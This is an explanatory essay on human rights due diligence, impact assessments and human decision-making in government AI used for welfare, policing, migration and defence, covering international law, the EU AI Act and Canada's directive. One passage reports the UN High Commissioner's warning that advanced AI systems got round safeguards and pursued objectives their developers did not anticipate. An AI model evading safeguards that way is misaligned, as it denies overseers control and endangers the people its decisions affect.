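# Human rights due diligence and human determination in government AI systems

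## Government decisions made with AI, and the rights they affect

Governments use AI systems to help decide who receives benefits, whom the police stop, who may enter a country and, in war, whom armed forces attack. Mistakes in these decisions can deprive people of their income, liberty or lives, and the United Nations and other international bodies have asked states to adopt safeguards. One is human rights due diligence, the continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm to human rights. Another is impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights, made before the system goes into use and updated afterwards. The most demanding safeguard for officials is human determination, in which a person makes the decision and answers for it, using the system's output as at most one input.

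There is no agreed definition of AI. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) deliberately gives none, because any definition would have to change with the technology. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), uses the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In government, the output is often a score. To produce it, developers use software to find which features of past cases went along with a known outcome, then apply that pattern to new cases.

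### Deciding, recommending and selecting

A system makes the decision itself if its output takes effect before any official has considered the case. The UK uses automated decision-making in this way for electronic travel authorisations, the permits that many visitors who don't need a visa must get before they travel. The International Bar Association warned in *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* that getting these decisions right would matter much more after full enforcement, then due in 2026, because knowingly travelling without a permit may then be a criminal offence.

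Other systems recommend an outcome for a particular person, which an official accepts or refuses. New Jersey courts have worked this way since 2017, using the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula that researchers fitted to past cases. It uses facts such as a defendant's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates to score the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court and the risk of a new arrest. The court's guidelines convert the scores into a recommended level of supervision before trial, and the judge decides. The formula is much simpler than most of what people now call AI, but the judge would have the same role with a more complex model.

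In immigration, the UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, it recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group calls it an AI tool, while the Home Office told the ICO, the British information regulator, that it belongs to a programme of "business rules" that saves staff from searching for the next suitable case or action. How caseworkers treat the recommendation matters much more to the migrant than whether such rules count as AI, and the two sides disagree about how caseworkers treat it. In a complaint of August 2025, reported by Computer Weekly, Privacy International alleged that "design nudges" push caseworkers to accept the tool's recommendations with little scrutiny.

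Some AI systems only select cases for attention and leave the outcome open. When police in London use live facial recognition, cameras film a street, software compares passing faces with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop a person who matches. In welfare, the UK Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects claims to Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, so that the payments can be checked for errors. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case.

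Officials rely heavily on the distinction between selecting cases and deciding them. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister's reply, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department uses no such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. News of the Universal Credit trial followed in November. The reply and the news can both be true, since a check on a payment is not a fraud investigation, and "directly" does not rule out a model that chooses which claims staff examine. New York City's child protection agency goes further, holding that its algorithms need no public oversight because they merely prioritise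 cases for staff, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical account.

That argument is weak because an investigation affects a family whatever its result, and somebody chose that family over others. Selection also shapes the evidence used for later selection. Defector reports that the New York score counts a family's past involvement with the agency, even where the agency found no abuse or neglect. The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius described the same feedback loop in policing in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). If police watch a neighbourhood closely although its crime level is average, they record more crime there than elsewhere. A model trained on those records then marks the neighbourhood as risky, and the police return in greater numbers.

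The three labels also describe a system's place in a procedure, so changing the procedure can change the label even if the code stays the same. A useful way to classify a system is to ask what happens to the person affected if the official does nothing.

### An invented welfare score

In this invented example, a welfare agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and has overpaid 2,000 of them. Its scoring system checks all 100,000 records and flags 5,000 people as probably overpaid. Payment to a flagged person stops unless an officer clears the flag.

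| Invented example | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 94,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A false flag is a case that the system marks as suspect although nothing is wrong. In this invented example, 3,800 of the 5,000 flags are false and 1,200, or 24%, are right. The agency could make the same score look better by reporting that it classifies 95.4% of all recipients correctly (1,200 plus 94,200 out of 100,000). Overall accuracy is close to useless when the thing sought is rare. A score that flagged nobody would classify 98% of recipients correctly while finding no overpayments.

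The score does work better than random selection. If officers reviewed 5,000 people chosen at random, they would expect to find 100 who were overpaid and to needlessly review 4,900 whose payments were correct. Using the invented score, they find twelve times as many overpayments and needlessly review 1,100 fewer people. The 24% figure is also plausible. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of the British reviews identify a payment error.

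The rule attached to the score makes the invented scheme dangerous. Officially, the score selects cases for officers to examine. But if an officer is ill, or has forty files and time for ten, payments still stop in the unexamined cases, so the score alone has decided them.

### The rights at stake, and when a state may limit them

The UN Human Rights Council's resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), lists rights that AI can endanger when safeguards are missing. Most of these rights have their legal basis in two 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

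An agency affects people's privacy as soon as it gathers and combines their records to score them, even before it flags anyone. Equality is at risk when errors fall more heavily on some groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab said that earlier tools used by the British benefits department had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. A fair hearing requires that people can learn the case against them and answer it before someone impartial, which is hard when a score is unexplained. The department told IBTimes UK that some of its model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The concern about fraud is reasonable, but confidentiality leaves honest claimants guessing why they were flagged. An effective remedy requires someone with the power to correct the wrong, here by restoring the payment and compensating the claimant for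 the loss. The invented scheme most directly affects the right to social security, because a claimant may need the benefit to pay rent. The right to life is at stake in military targeting, and sometimes in policing.

States may limit some of these rights, including privacy and social security, if the limit meets four conditions. It must have a basis in law that people can find and understand (legality). It must serve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim about as well. Finally, its harm must not outweigh its gain. Lawyers call this last condition proportionality in the narrow sense, but they also use "proportionality" for the last three conditions together. The UN human rights office said in 2021 that states must apply these requirements consistently to AI, in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in *UN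 human rights office publishes report on artificial intelligence's human rights impact*. UNESCO likewise accepts only limits that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

Some protections cannot be relaxed in this way. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing even in a public emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, regards the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. Under the right to equality, the state must show an objective and reasonable ground for treating people differently, and a correlation found by a model is not obviously such a ground.

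The test is strictest when applied to each step of a scheme separately. In the invented agency, recovering public money is plainly a legitimate aim, and a clear statute could supply the legal basis. Scoring the records and sending 5,000 files to officers might well pass. Stopping payments before an officer has looked at the file is much harder to defend. If the agency kept paying until then, it would find the same 1,200 overpayments, but would overpay those people for some weeks longer. To show that the stop was necessary, it would need evidence that it could not recover that money later. Even then, it would have to weigh the money against the harm to 3,800 people who lose income they are entitled to.

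### What a state owes, and why it is not just another user

Human rights law requires states to respect, protect and fulfil rights. Respecting a right means not violating it through the state's own acts. Protecting it means preventing others, including companies, from violating it. Fulfilling it means taking active steps, with laws, money and institutions, so that people can enjoy the right in practice. The UN human rights office applied these duties to AI in a June 2026 report. According to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office's position is that states bear direct responsibility for the AI they use in welfare, policing, migration, justice and the military.

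All three duties can apply to a single system. If the invented agency bought its score from a company, the duty to respect would govern its decision to stop payments. The duty to protect would require the state to regulate how the seller handles claimants' data, and the duty to fulfil would require a working appeal route and benefits paid on time. Such purchases are common. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, counts over 1,500 British public-sector AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. States keep their duties when they buy a system. When they act as economic actors, they "remain the primary duty bearer", according to a UN statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*.

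Companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and a bank's or an employer's model can do serious damage. But an applicant turned down by one bank can usually try another, while a welfare claimant cannot go to a rival agency and a defendant cannot choose a different court. According to IamExpat's *EU border delays hit 5 hours as ETIAS scam sites spread*, non-EU visitors on short stays in Europe's Schengen area now generally have to give facial images and fingerprints to the Entry/Exit System, which has been in full operation since April 2026. Their alternative is to stay away. The state can also enforce its mistakes by cutting a benefit, detaining or deporting someone, or using force.

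The contrast has limits, since some companies face little competition and are hard to leave. Scale also matters for both. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, a commentary on the 2026 report, García Salamanca notes that errors can spread quickly, even at low rates, when automated decisions reach whole populations. In the invented example, fewer than 4% of correctly paid recipients are falsely flagged, but that is still 3,800 people with nowhere else to apply.

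An agency's interests can also differ from those of the people it serves. American states face financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and they are now spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications before benefits go out, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Fewer errors would help recipients too, but the penalties give agencies a reason to hold up doubtful payments, which leaves recipients waiting for their benefits.

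### Which texts ask for the safeguards, and whether they bind

The main international texts recommending these safeguards do not themselves bind states. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, and UNESCO recommends that they apply it "on a voluntary basis". In resolution 53/29, adopted without a vote in July 2023, the UN Human Rights Council highlighted the need for impact assessment, due diligence, effective remedies and human oversight, which means people watching, correcting or stopping a system. In UN drafting, "highlights" is a weak verb that creates no duty. The Council adopted a successor, resolution 59/11, also called *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), on 7 July 2025, again without a vote. In December 2025 the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, passed resolution 80/215 by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions.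 Such a majority carries political weight, but under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations on a subject like this.

The two Covenants bind every state that has ratified them, whether an official or a machine makes the decision. The United States has never ratified the Covenant that contains the right to social security, so a food-stamp recipient there has to rely on domestic law. Europe has newer rules specific to AI. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems and requires some users of others to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has drawn up a Framework Convention on AI, which the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls the first legally binding international instrument in the field. It covers public authorities and private actors working for them, with exemptions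 for national security and defence.

The resolutions are therefore best read as agreed descriptions of careful compliance with older duties. The UN human rights office took that view further in its 2026 report, which resolution 59/11 had requested. According to García Salamanca, the office argues that general international law already obliges states to exercise due diligence, and that states can no longer claim not to know about risks as well documented as biased and mistaken outputs. He also points out that the report does little to explore how anyone would enforce the obligation against a state that lacks the will or the skill to meet it.

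## What human rights due diligence requires of a state

International lawyers use "due diligence" to mean the standard of care by which a court judges whether a state did enough to stop somebody else from causing harm. Companies use it to mean an investigation, such as the checks a buyer makes before taking over another firm. The UN human rights office drew on both meanings in its June 2026 report on AI, and combining them creates a problem when the state itself does the harm.

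### The duty of care between states

The legal standard grew out of disputes about harm that crossed borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, drifted into the American state of Washington and damaged crops and trees. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, reasoning in its final award in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another country. Besides awarding compensation, the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to keep recording the gas and the weather.

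In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it inferred from the close watch Albania kept on the channel that Albania must have known about them. A Council of Europe paper describes the resulting duty: a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court added that control over a territory does not by itself prove that a state knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there.

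In both cases, the standard protected one state from another. Human rights courts later used it to protect individuals from private violence. In 1988, in a case about a student who disappeared in Honduras, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for a private person's crime if it fails to use due diligence to prevent or respond to it.

Ten years later the European Court of Human Rights set a stricter test in *Osman v United Kingdom*, a case brought by a murdered man's family. The family had to show that the police knew or ought to have known, at the time, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and that they failed to take reasonable measures against it. The family lost on that point because they could not identify a moment when the police should have seen such a risk. "Ought to have known" therefore refers to what a competent authority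 could have found out at the time, without hindsight.

### The process for companies

The business meaning of due diligence entered human rights policy through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011 (UN Human Rights Council, 2021). Under the Principles, a company should assess how its work and its business relationships affect people's rights, act on what it finds, track whether its response works, and tell outsiders what it has done. It should repeat these steps as its business or its surroundings change. A small firm can use a simpler process than a large one, unless the harm it might cause is severe.

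A company that causes a harm should stop and help to remedy it. If a business partner causes the harm, the company should use its leverage, meaning its power to change the partner's behaviour. A company that sold the hypothetical welfare score would have to check its own training data for bias and ask how the agency planned to use the flags. If it learns that the agency stops payments before an officer looks at the file, it should press for a change and consider withdrawing if the agency refuses.

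The Principles are not a treaty, and their official commentary warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically free them from liability. Under the Principles, states should supervise companies that deliver public services for them and promote respect for rights among the companies they buy from.

A court applying the legal standard of due diligence usually considers whether a state did enough to prevent a harm that has already occurred. Companies start their due diligence process before any harm occurs, but the process includes no court to decide how much is enough. There is a practical case for combining the two, because the process sets out the work officials should do, and others can use the legal standard to judge whether they did it properly.

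### How the UN human rights office applies both to AI

The office published its report (UN document A/HRC/62/33) on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office thought states' own obligations over AI had received comparatively little attention.

The office does not accept ignorance as an excuse, because it judges states by what they can foresee. As García Salamanca explains, the duty covers any risk that the scientific literature already documents, whether or not the state knew of it. This is much wider than the duty in *Osman*, where the danger had to be immediate and threaten an identified person. The wider duty is reasonable as a ground for investigating. If research showed that other agencies' fraud scores wrongly flag disabled people, the invented agency would have a reason to check its own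 score, though the research would not prove that its score does the same.

The office adds that AI makes care harder because many systems are opaque, so officials may be unable to explain a result. The problem grows when several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) act on one another's output. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that Volker Türk, the High Commissioner who heads the office, warned in September 2026 that advanced systems had got round safeguards and pursued objectives their developers had not anticipated. An agency that let AI agents process claims would have to watch for such behaviour, which an ordinary welfare score can't produce.

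AI systems also make due diligence harder because they operate at scale, depend on large amounts of personal data, and use correlations that may not be causal. Data brokers, labelling contractors, cloud companies and others in several countries help make a system, and no single state oversees all of them. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, point out that the same system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another.

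According to García Salamanca, the office concludes that these features raise the standard of care. The law does not normally blame a state for missing what it had no means of seeing, but the office has the better argument for a state's own systems, because a government that cannot explain a score can keep using caseworkers. Its argument is weaker for AI that private companies use, where the government did not choose the opaque system and may have no power over the suppliers.

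The office drew the content of this higher standard from climate law. In a May 2025 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court described "enhanced" due diligence for the climate emergency. It includes independent monitoring, transparency, access to a remedy, and comprehensive, forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science. The office applies all of these elements to AI.

The opinion's legal reach is limited because it is advisory and the court interprets human rights treaties of the Americas. Climate Rights International (2026) reports that the International Court of Justice, in its own climate opinion, also found a "stringent" duty of due diligence in customary law, which binds states generally. But that duty concerns significant harm across borders, and the harm a welfare agency causes falls mostly on people in its own country.

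The scientific comparison is imperfect too. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so every state can use the same research. But an agency can infer little about a score's error rate from tests at another agency, where the claimants and records differ. For most government AI, the best available science will therefore have to include tests of each system where officials use it.

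The office groups this work into four functions. The first is prevention, which relies on impact assessments that may in some cases lead to a duty not to use a system at all. Second, the state must regulate companies through what the office calls a "smart mix" of binding and voluntary measures. Third, it must provide accountability and remedies, which secrecy often obstructs. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists a lack of transparency and the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the problems with existing protections. The fourth function is public participation and international cooperation.

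The office bases participation on Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the right to take part in public affairs. This basis is narrow because Article 25 protects only citizens, and so doesn't cover most of the people whom border systems assess. The UN Human Rights Committee also decided in a 1991 Canadian case that a directly affected group has no unconditional right to choose how it takes part. Consulting affected people is still a good way to discover harm, even where Article 25 doesn't require it.

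Human rights due diligence must also catch harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, as CADE notes in its summary. In the invented agency, disabled claimants received false flags twice as often as others, but nobody could discover this by reading a single file. Someone would have to count the false flags in each group, and the agency would have to keep the records needed to do so.

García Salamanca thinks the office's argument effectively shifts the burden of proof. The office combines foreseeability with the precautionary principle, under which a state acts against a serious risk before the evidence is complete. The state would then have to show that a system is safe, rather than the people it affects having to prove harm. Türk made a similar point in July 2026 when he compared AI with new drugs, which he said go through 10 to 15 years of trials and review before they reach the market,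 according to a United Nations transcript. In medicine, however, a regulator separate from the manufacturer judges the evidence. A government that assesses its own AI is in the manufacturer's position, so the office also asks for independent assessments and oversight bodies.

### Whether careful conduct can excuse a violation

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes all reasonable steps to prevent a private crime has met the duty, even if the crime still happens. The rule for acts by a state's own officials is stricter. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, an official's act counts as the state's act, even when the official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. If that act breaches one of the state's obligations, the state is responsible, and careful preparation is not a general defence.

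Suppose the invented agency tested its score, consulted claimants and published the results, but then stopped a correctly paid claimant's payments for six weeks without notice or a way to object. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said in 2007 that authorities may suspend a benefit only on reasonable grounds and with due process. The claimant got no due process, whatever the agency did beforehand, so judging the agency by its diligence would apply the wrong test and a lenient one.

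Outsourcing does not necessarily mean that the state is held only to the lenient test of due diligence. If the law empowers a contractor to decide who receives benefits, the contractor's decisions count as acts of the state. If a company only supplies the score, due diligence is the test only for how the state regulated and supervised the company. The state is still responsible for the payments that its officials stop.

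This objection to the term "due diligence" is sound, though it does not apply equally to every right. Some rights already include a standard of care. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had killed three IRA members in Gibraltar after being told, wrongly, that the suspects could set off a bomb by remote control. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this and did not find that the shooting in itself violated the right to life. But it held the United Kingdom responsible, by ten votes to nine, for how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, partly because they had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. An agency makes a similar mistake, usually with less at stake, when it acts on a score without allowing for the possibility that the system has wrongly flagged someone.

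The best defense of the term "human rights due diligence" is that it adds a duty to investigate before acting. The International Court of Justice has already treated investigation as a separate duty in environmental law. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

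On the same reasoning, a state could be at fault for starting to use an untested welfare score even if nobody could yet show an injury. It makes sense to extend a rule about rivers to benefit claims, though courts need not do so. People can rarely detect a pattern of errors from their own case, and by the time they can, the agency may have repeated the error thousands of times.

Human rights due diligence is therefore an additional duty for a state that uses its own AI. If the hypothetical agency never investigated, it has failed in that duty. If it investigated well and still cut off somebody's benefit unlawfully, it has violated that person's rights and owes a remedy. The claimant should not have to prove carelessness to get the money back.

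### What a government needs from a contract

An agency that buys a system can only investigate what the seller lets it see. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights calls procurement a key point at which states can prevent harm. According to García Salamanca, the UN human rights office found that many countries require public authorities to assess impacts in general terms but have no binding standards for buying the private AI systems that run public services.

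To explain why the system flagged a claimant, the hypothetical agency would need to know which facts the score uses, where the training data came from and what the system does badly. The Working Group recommends that states require clear documentation of a system's capabilities, limitations and data sources. If the seller withholds all of this as a trade secret, an officer can tell a claimant only that the computer flagged them.

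The agency would also need the right to test the score on its own past cases before any payment depends on it, and again after each update. A seller's accuracy figure from another region, or from a period with different benefit rules, is a poor substitute. The contract should let outside experts repeat the tests, since the agency's staff may lack the skill or may want the project to succeed.

Logs matter most when something has gone wrong. A useful log records the version of the score, the data it used, the time of the flag and what the officer did next. If a claimant proves on appeal that their score was wrong because of an error in handling a change of address, the agency can search the logs for others affected by the same error. Without logs, it can compensate that claimant but has no easy way to find the others.

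The contract's exit terms determine whether the agency can act when it learns of problems with the system. The agency should be able to suspend the score without a heavy penalty, keep its records in a form that other software can read, and continue paying benefits in the meantime. The Working Group describes a case in Helsingør, Denmark, where the municipality had bought Google's software and Chromebook laptops for its primary schools. In 2022 the Danish data protection authority suspended their use because nobody had dealt with the risk that pupils' personal data would go to Google. A school or welfare office that has built its work around such a product can't replace it quickly.

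Agencies often fail to get these terms. The Working Group notes that only a few large companies develop AI, which limits the choice of seller and can lock a government in to one of them. Sellers understand the technology far better than buyers do. Procurement staff have little time to question sellers' claims, and many know little about human rights law. Governments often know little about which AI systems they already use, so they may need to take an inventory first. Venturini and Meira add that large technology companies have more resources than some of the countries they negotiate with, many of which are in the Global South.

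The Working Group based its findings on more than 75 written submissions, expert interviews and consultations. It did not sample contracts and count how many lacked a right to test, so its work does not show how common each failing is. Its account of the causes is still plausible, since a small authority buying from a large software company would face the same disadvantages in any market.

Standard contract terms can help public buyers who lack expertise, and they save each local authority from drafting its own. Chile has issued tender language for requesting statistical measures of fairness, extra data protection and an analysis of bias from suppliers. The Working Group cites the European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI as an example of common terms. Buyers still need someone who can read the bias analysis and knows when to reject it.

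For that reason, Sanchez-Graells (2025), in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, argues that public-sector skill must come first, because regulation through procurement cannot be effective if the state lacks the capacity to carry it out. He warns that governments are accumulating systems that nobody has properly checked for risks, and concludes that they should adopt AI more slowly. Delay also has drawbacks, because the manual procedures that remain in use produce errors too. But a government can reverse a delay more easily than the adoption of an unsuitable system. It can still adopt a good system a year late, but after a year with an unsuitable one, contracts, staff and other software may depend on it.

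### Exemptions for security and defence

The two main European instruments on AI exempt much of the state activity that can do the gravest harm.

| Area | EU AI Act | Council of Europe Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Does not cover systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes | Does not cover matters relating to national defence |
| National security | Does not cover systems used exclusively for this purpose | States need not apply the treaty, but must still respect international law, including human rights law |
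| Police and migration | Covered, with exceptions to the duty to publish information | Covered, unless the activity relates to national security |
| Companies acting for themselves | Covered | Each state chooses how to address the risks |

This exemption in the AI Act covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service buys a face-matching system to track suspected terrorists and the police later use it to find shoplifters, the police use falls under the Act. Outsiders may struggle to find out about such reuse. The Working Group reports that states use AI for defence and intelligence with little or no transparency. It also criticises exempting police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in the EU's public database.

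According to the Working Group, the Act also allows companies to export systems that the EU bans at home. This resembles the situation at Trail, where one country's industry did damage in another, but an exported surveillance system harms people only after a foreign buyer decides to use it. The older duty between states doesn't clearly cover that case.

The Framework Convention is described as a legally binding treaty, but it is also limited in that it binds only signatories that have ratified it. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed that day. Signing alone does not oblige a state to apply the treaty. The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

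Human rights law still applies where either instrument grants an exemption. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no general exception for armies or intelligence services. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some of its obligations, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In armed conflict the laws of war also apply, and they raise separate questions about human control of weapons. The UN human rights office takes the view that the duty to investigate beforehand also covers military and national security uses.

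The European Court of Human Rights applied such scrutiny in 2021 in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*. British intelligence services were intercepting communications in bulk and using search terms to select messages for analysts to examine. The court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but it found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception and the controls on the search terms were too weak. Like the flags in a welfare system, the search terms determined whom officials would look at more closely.

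The exemptions mostly remove safeguards that would reveal a problem, such as public registers, required assessments and a supervisor for AI. A person wrongly selected by a security service keeps the rights to privacy and to a remedy, but may never learn that they have grounds for complaint. *Big Brother Watch* reached the court only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, leaked documents about the surveillance in 2013.

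## Impact assessments, and when they should stop a system

A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a planned system may affect people's rights, judged by the laws that protect those rights. The assessor identifies who would be affected, what each group could lose, how severe and lasting the loss would be, and what would prevent or repair it. The agency needs these findings while it can still change or drop the plan.

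Agencies may already have done a similar-looking study. The closest is the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. By law it covers more than data protection, but the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues, in a note for researchers seeking EU funding, that assessors pay little attention to other rights in practice. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero objects that assessors justify their final decision in data protection terms, which hides how they judged everything else. An agency could show that its records are accurate, secure and lawfully held without asking how six weeks without benefits would affect a tenant.

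An ethical assessment compares a system with values such as fairness or sustainability. It can cover matters that human rights law barely touches, such as the energy a model uses, but people cannot go to court to enforce a value. Mantelero's note *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) points out that the EU's traditional ethics review of research does not specifically focus on fundamental rights. A technical risk assessment covers the ways a system can fail, for example through inaccuracy or poor security. The invented welfare score could easily pass a technical assessment, because most of the harm comes from the rule that stops payments, which engineers testing the software would have no reason to examine.

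### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment, named after the rights in the EU Charter. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete one before they first use a high-risk AI system. Recital 96, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of such services. Banks that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life and health cover have the same duty.

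The legal category "high-risk" includes AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, along with many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 27 leaves out safety components in critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes these as systems for running road traffic, digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

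The European Commission's online text of *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain. The agency describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It sets out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and updates them if the facts change.

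Nothing on that list requires the agency to consider doing without AI or to show that the harm is proportionate. There is no score, and no result requires the agency to stop. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed barring an agency from using a system if it couldn't find a plan for reducing the risks, but the final law has no such rule. The Act's own list of breaches that carry fines doesn't include Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation whose data protection assessment shows a high risk it can't reduce must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing.

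As of December 2026, the Article 27 duty is not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which moved the start to 2 December 2027. The law's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when they were ready, but the Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on a fixed date.

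The Act will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency that starts using a score today could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the Act's high-risk rules apply, so an assessment meant to precede first use would come years late. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted a member of the European Parliament who saw it as an incentive to release the riskiest systems early, since those have the most obligations. The 2030 deadline weakens this incentive for public authorities, but an agency short of money still has a reason to deploy early.

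The Omnibus also lets agencies copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into the rights assessment, or refer to them. This saves work where the questions are the same, but it makes Mantelero's complaint more serious, since officials in a hurry can fill in the newer form with answers from the older one. A combined form can avoid this problem. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan document, has separate sections on whether a project needs each assessment.

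In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a draft template for data protection impact assessments, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). A draft template for the Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment followed on 16 November and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Agencies will have to use the final version, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

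### Three other instruments

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology, which its committee on AI adopted in November 2024, is guidance for states that join the Framework Convention on AI. The Convention requires these states to assess risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA to do it. Assessors begin by examining the setting in which people will use the system, and they consider early on whether AI suits the problem at all. They then consult the people affected and rate each possible harm by its gravity, how many people it would reach, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is. Finally, they write a plan that gives priority to avoiding harm, then to reducing it, and then to compensating for it. HUDERIA doesn't set a level of risk at which a government must reject a system, so a government could follow every step and still go ahead with a bad one. Its advantage over Article 27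 of the EU AI Act is that assessors have to talk to affected people and have a natural point at which to reject AI.

Canada has the most mechanical impact assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer more than 60 questions about risk and about 40 about safeguards, and publish the result. Software converts the risk answers into a percentage, which places the system at one of four levels.

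| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | The system may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | The system may | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

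Departments must also have at least one outside expert review a system at Levels II and III, and two at Level IV. These requirements give the score real consequences, which Article 27 lacks. But if a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A score of 55% would drop to about 47%, moving the system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Consultation and good documentation are valuable, but they don't make a wrongly refused benefit any less serious for the person who needed it.

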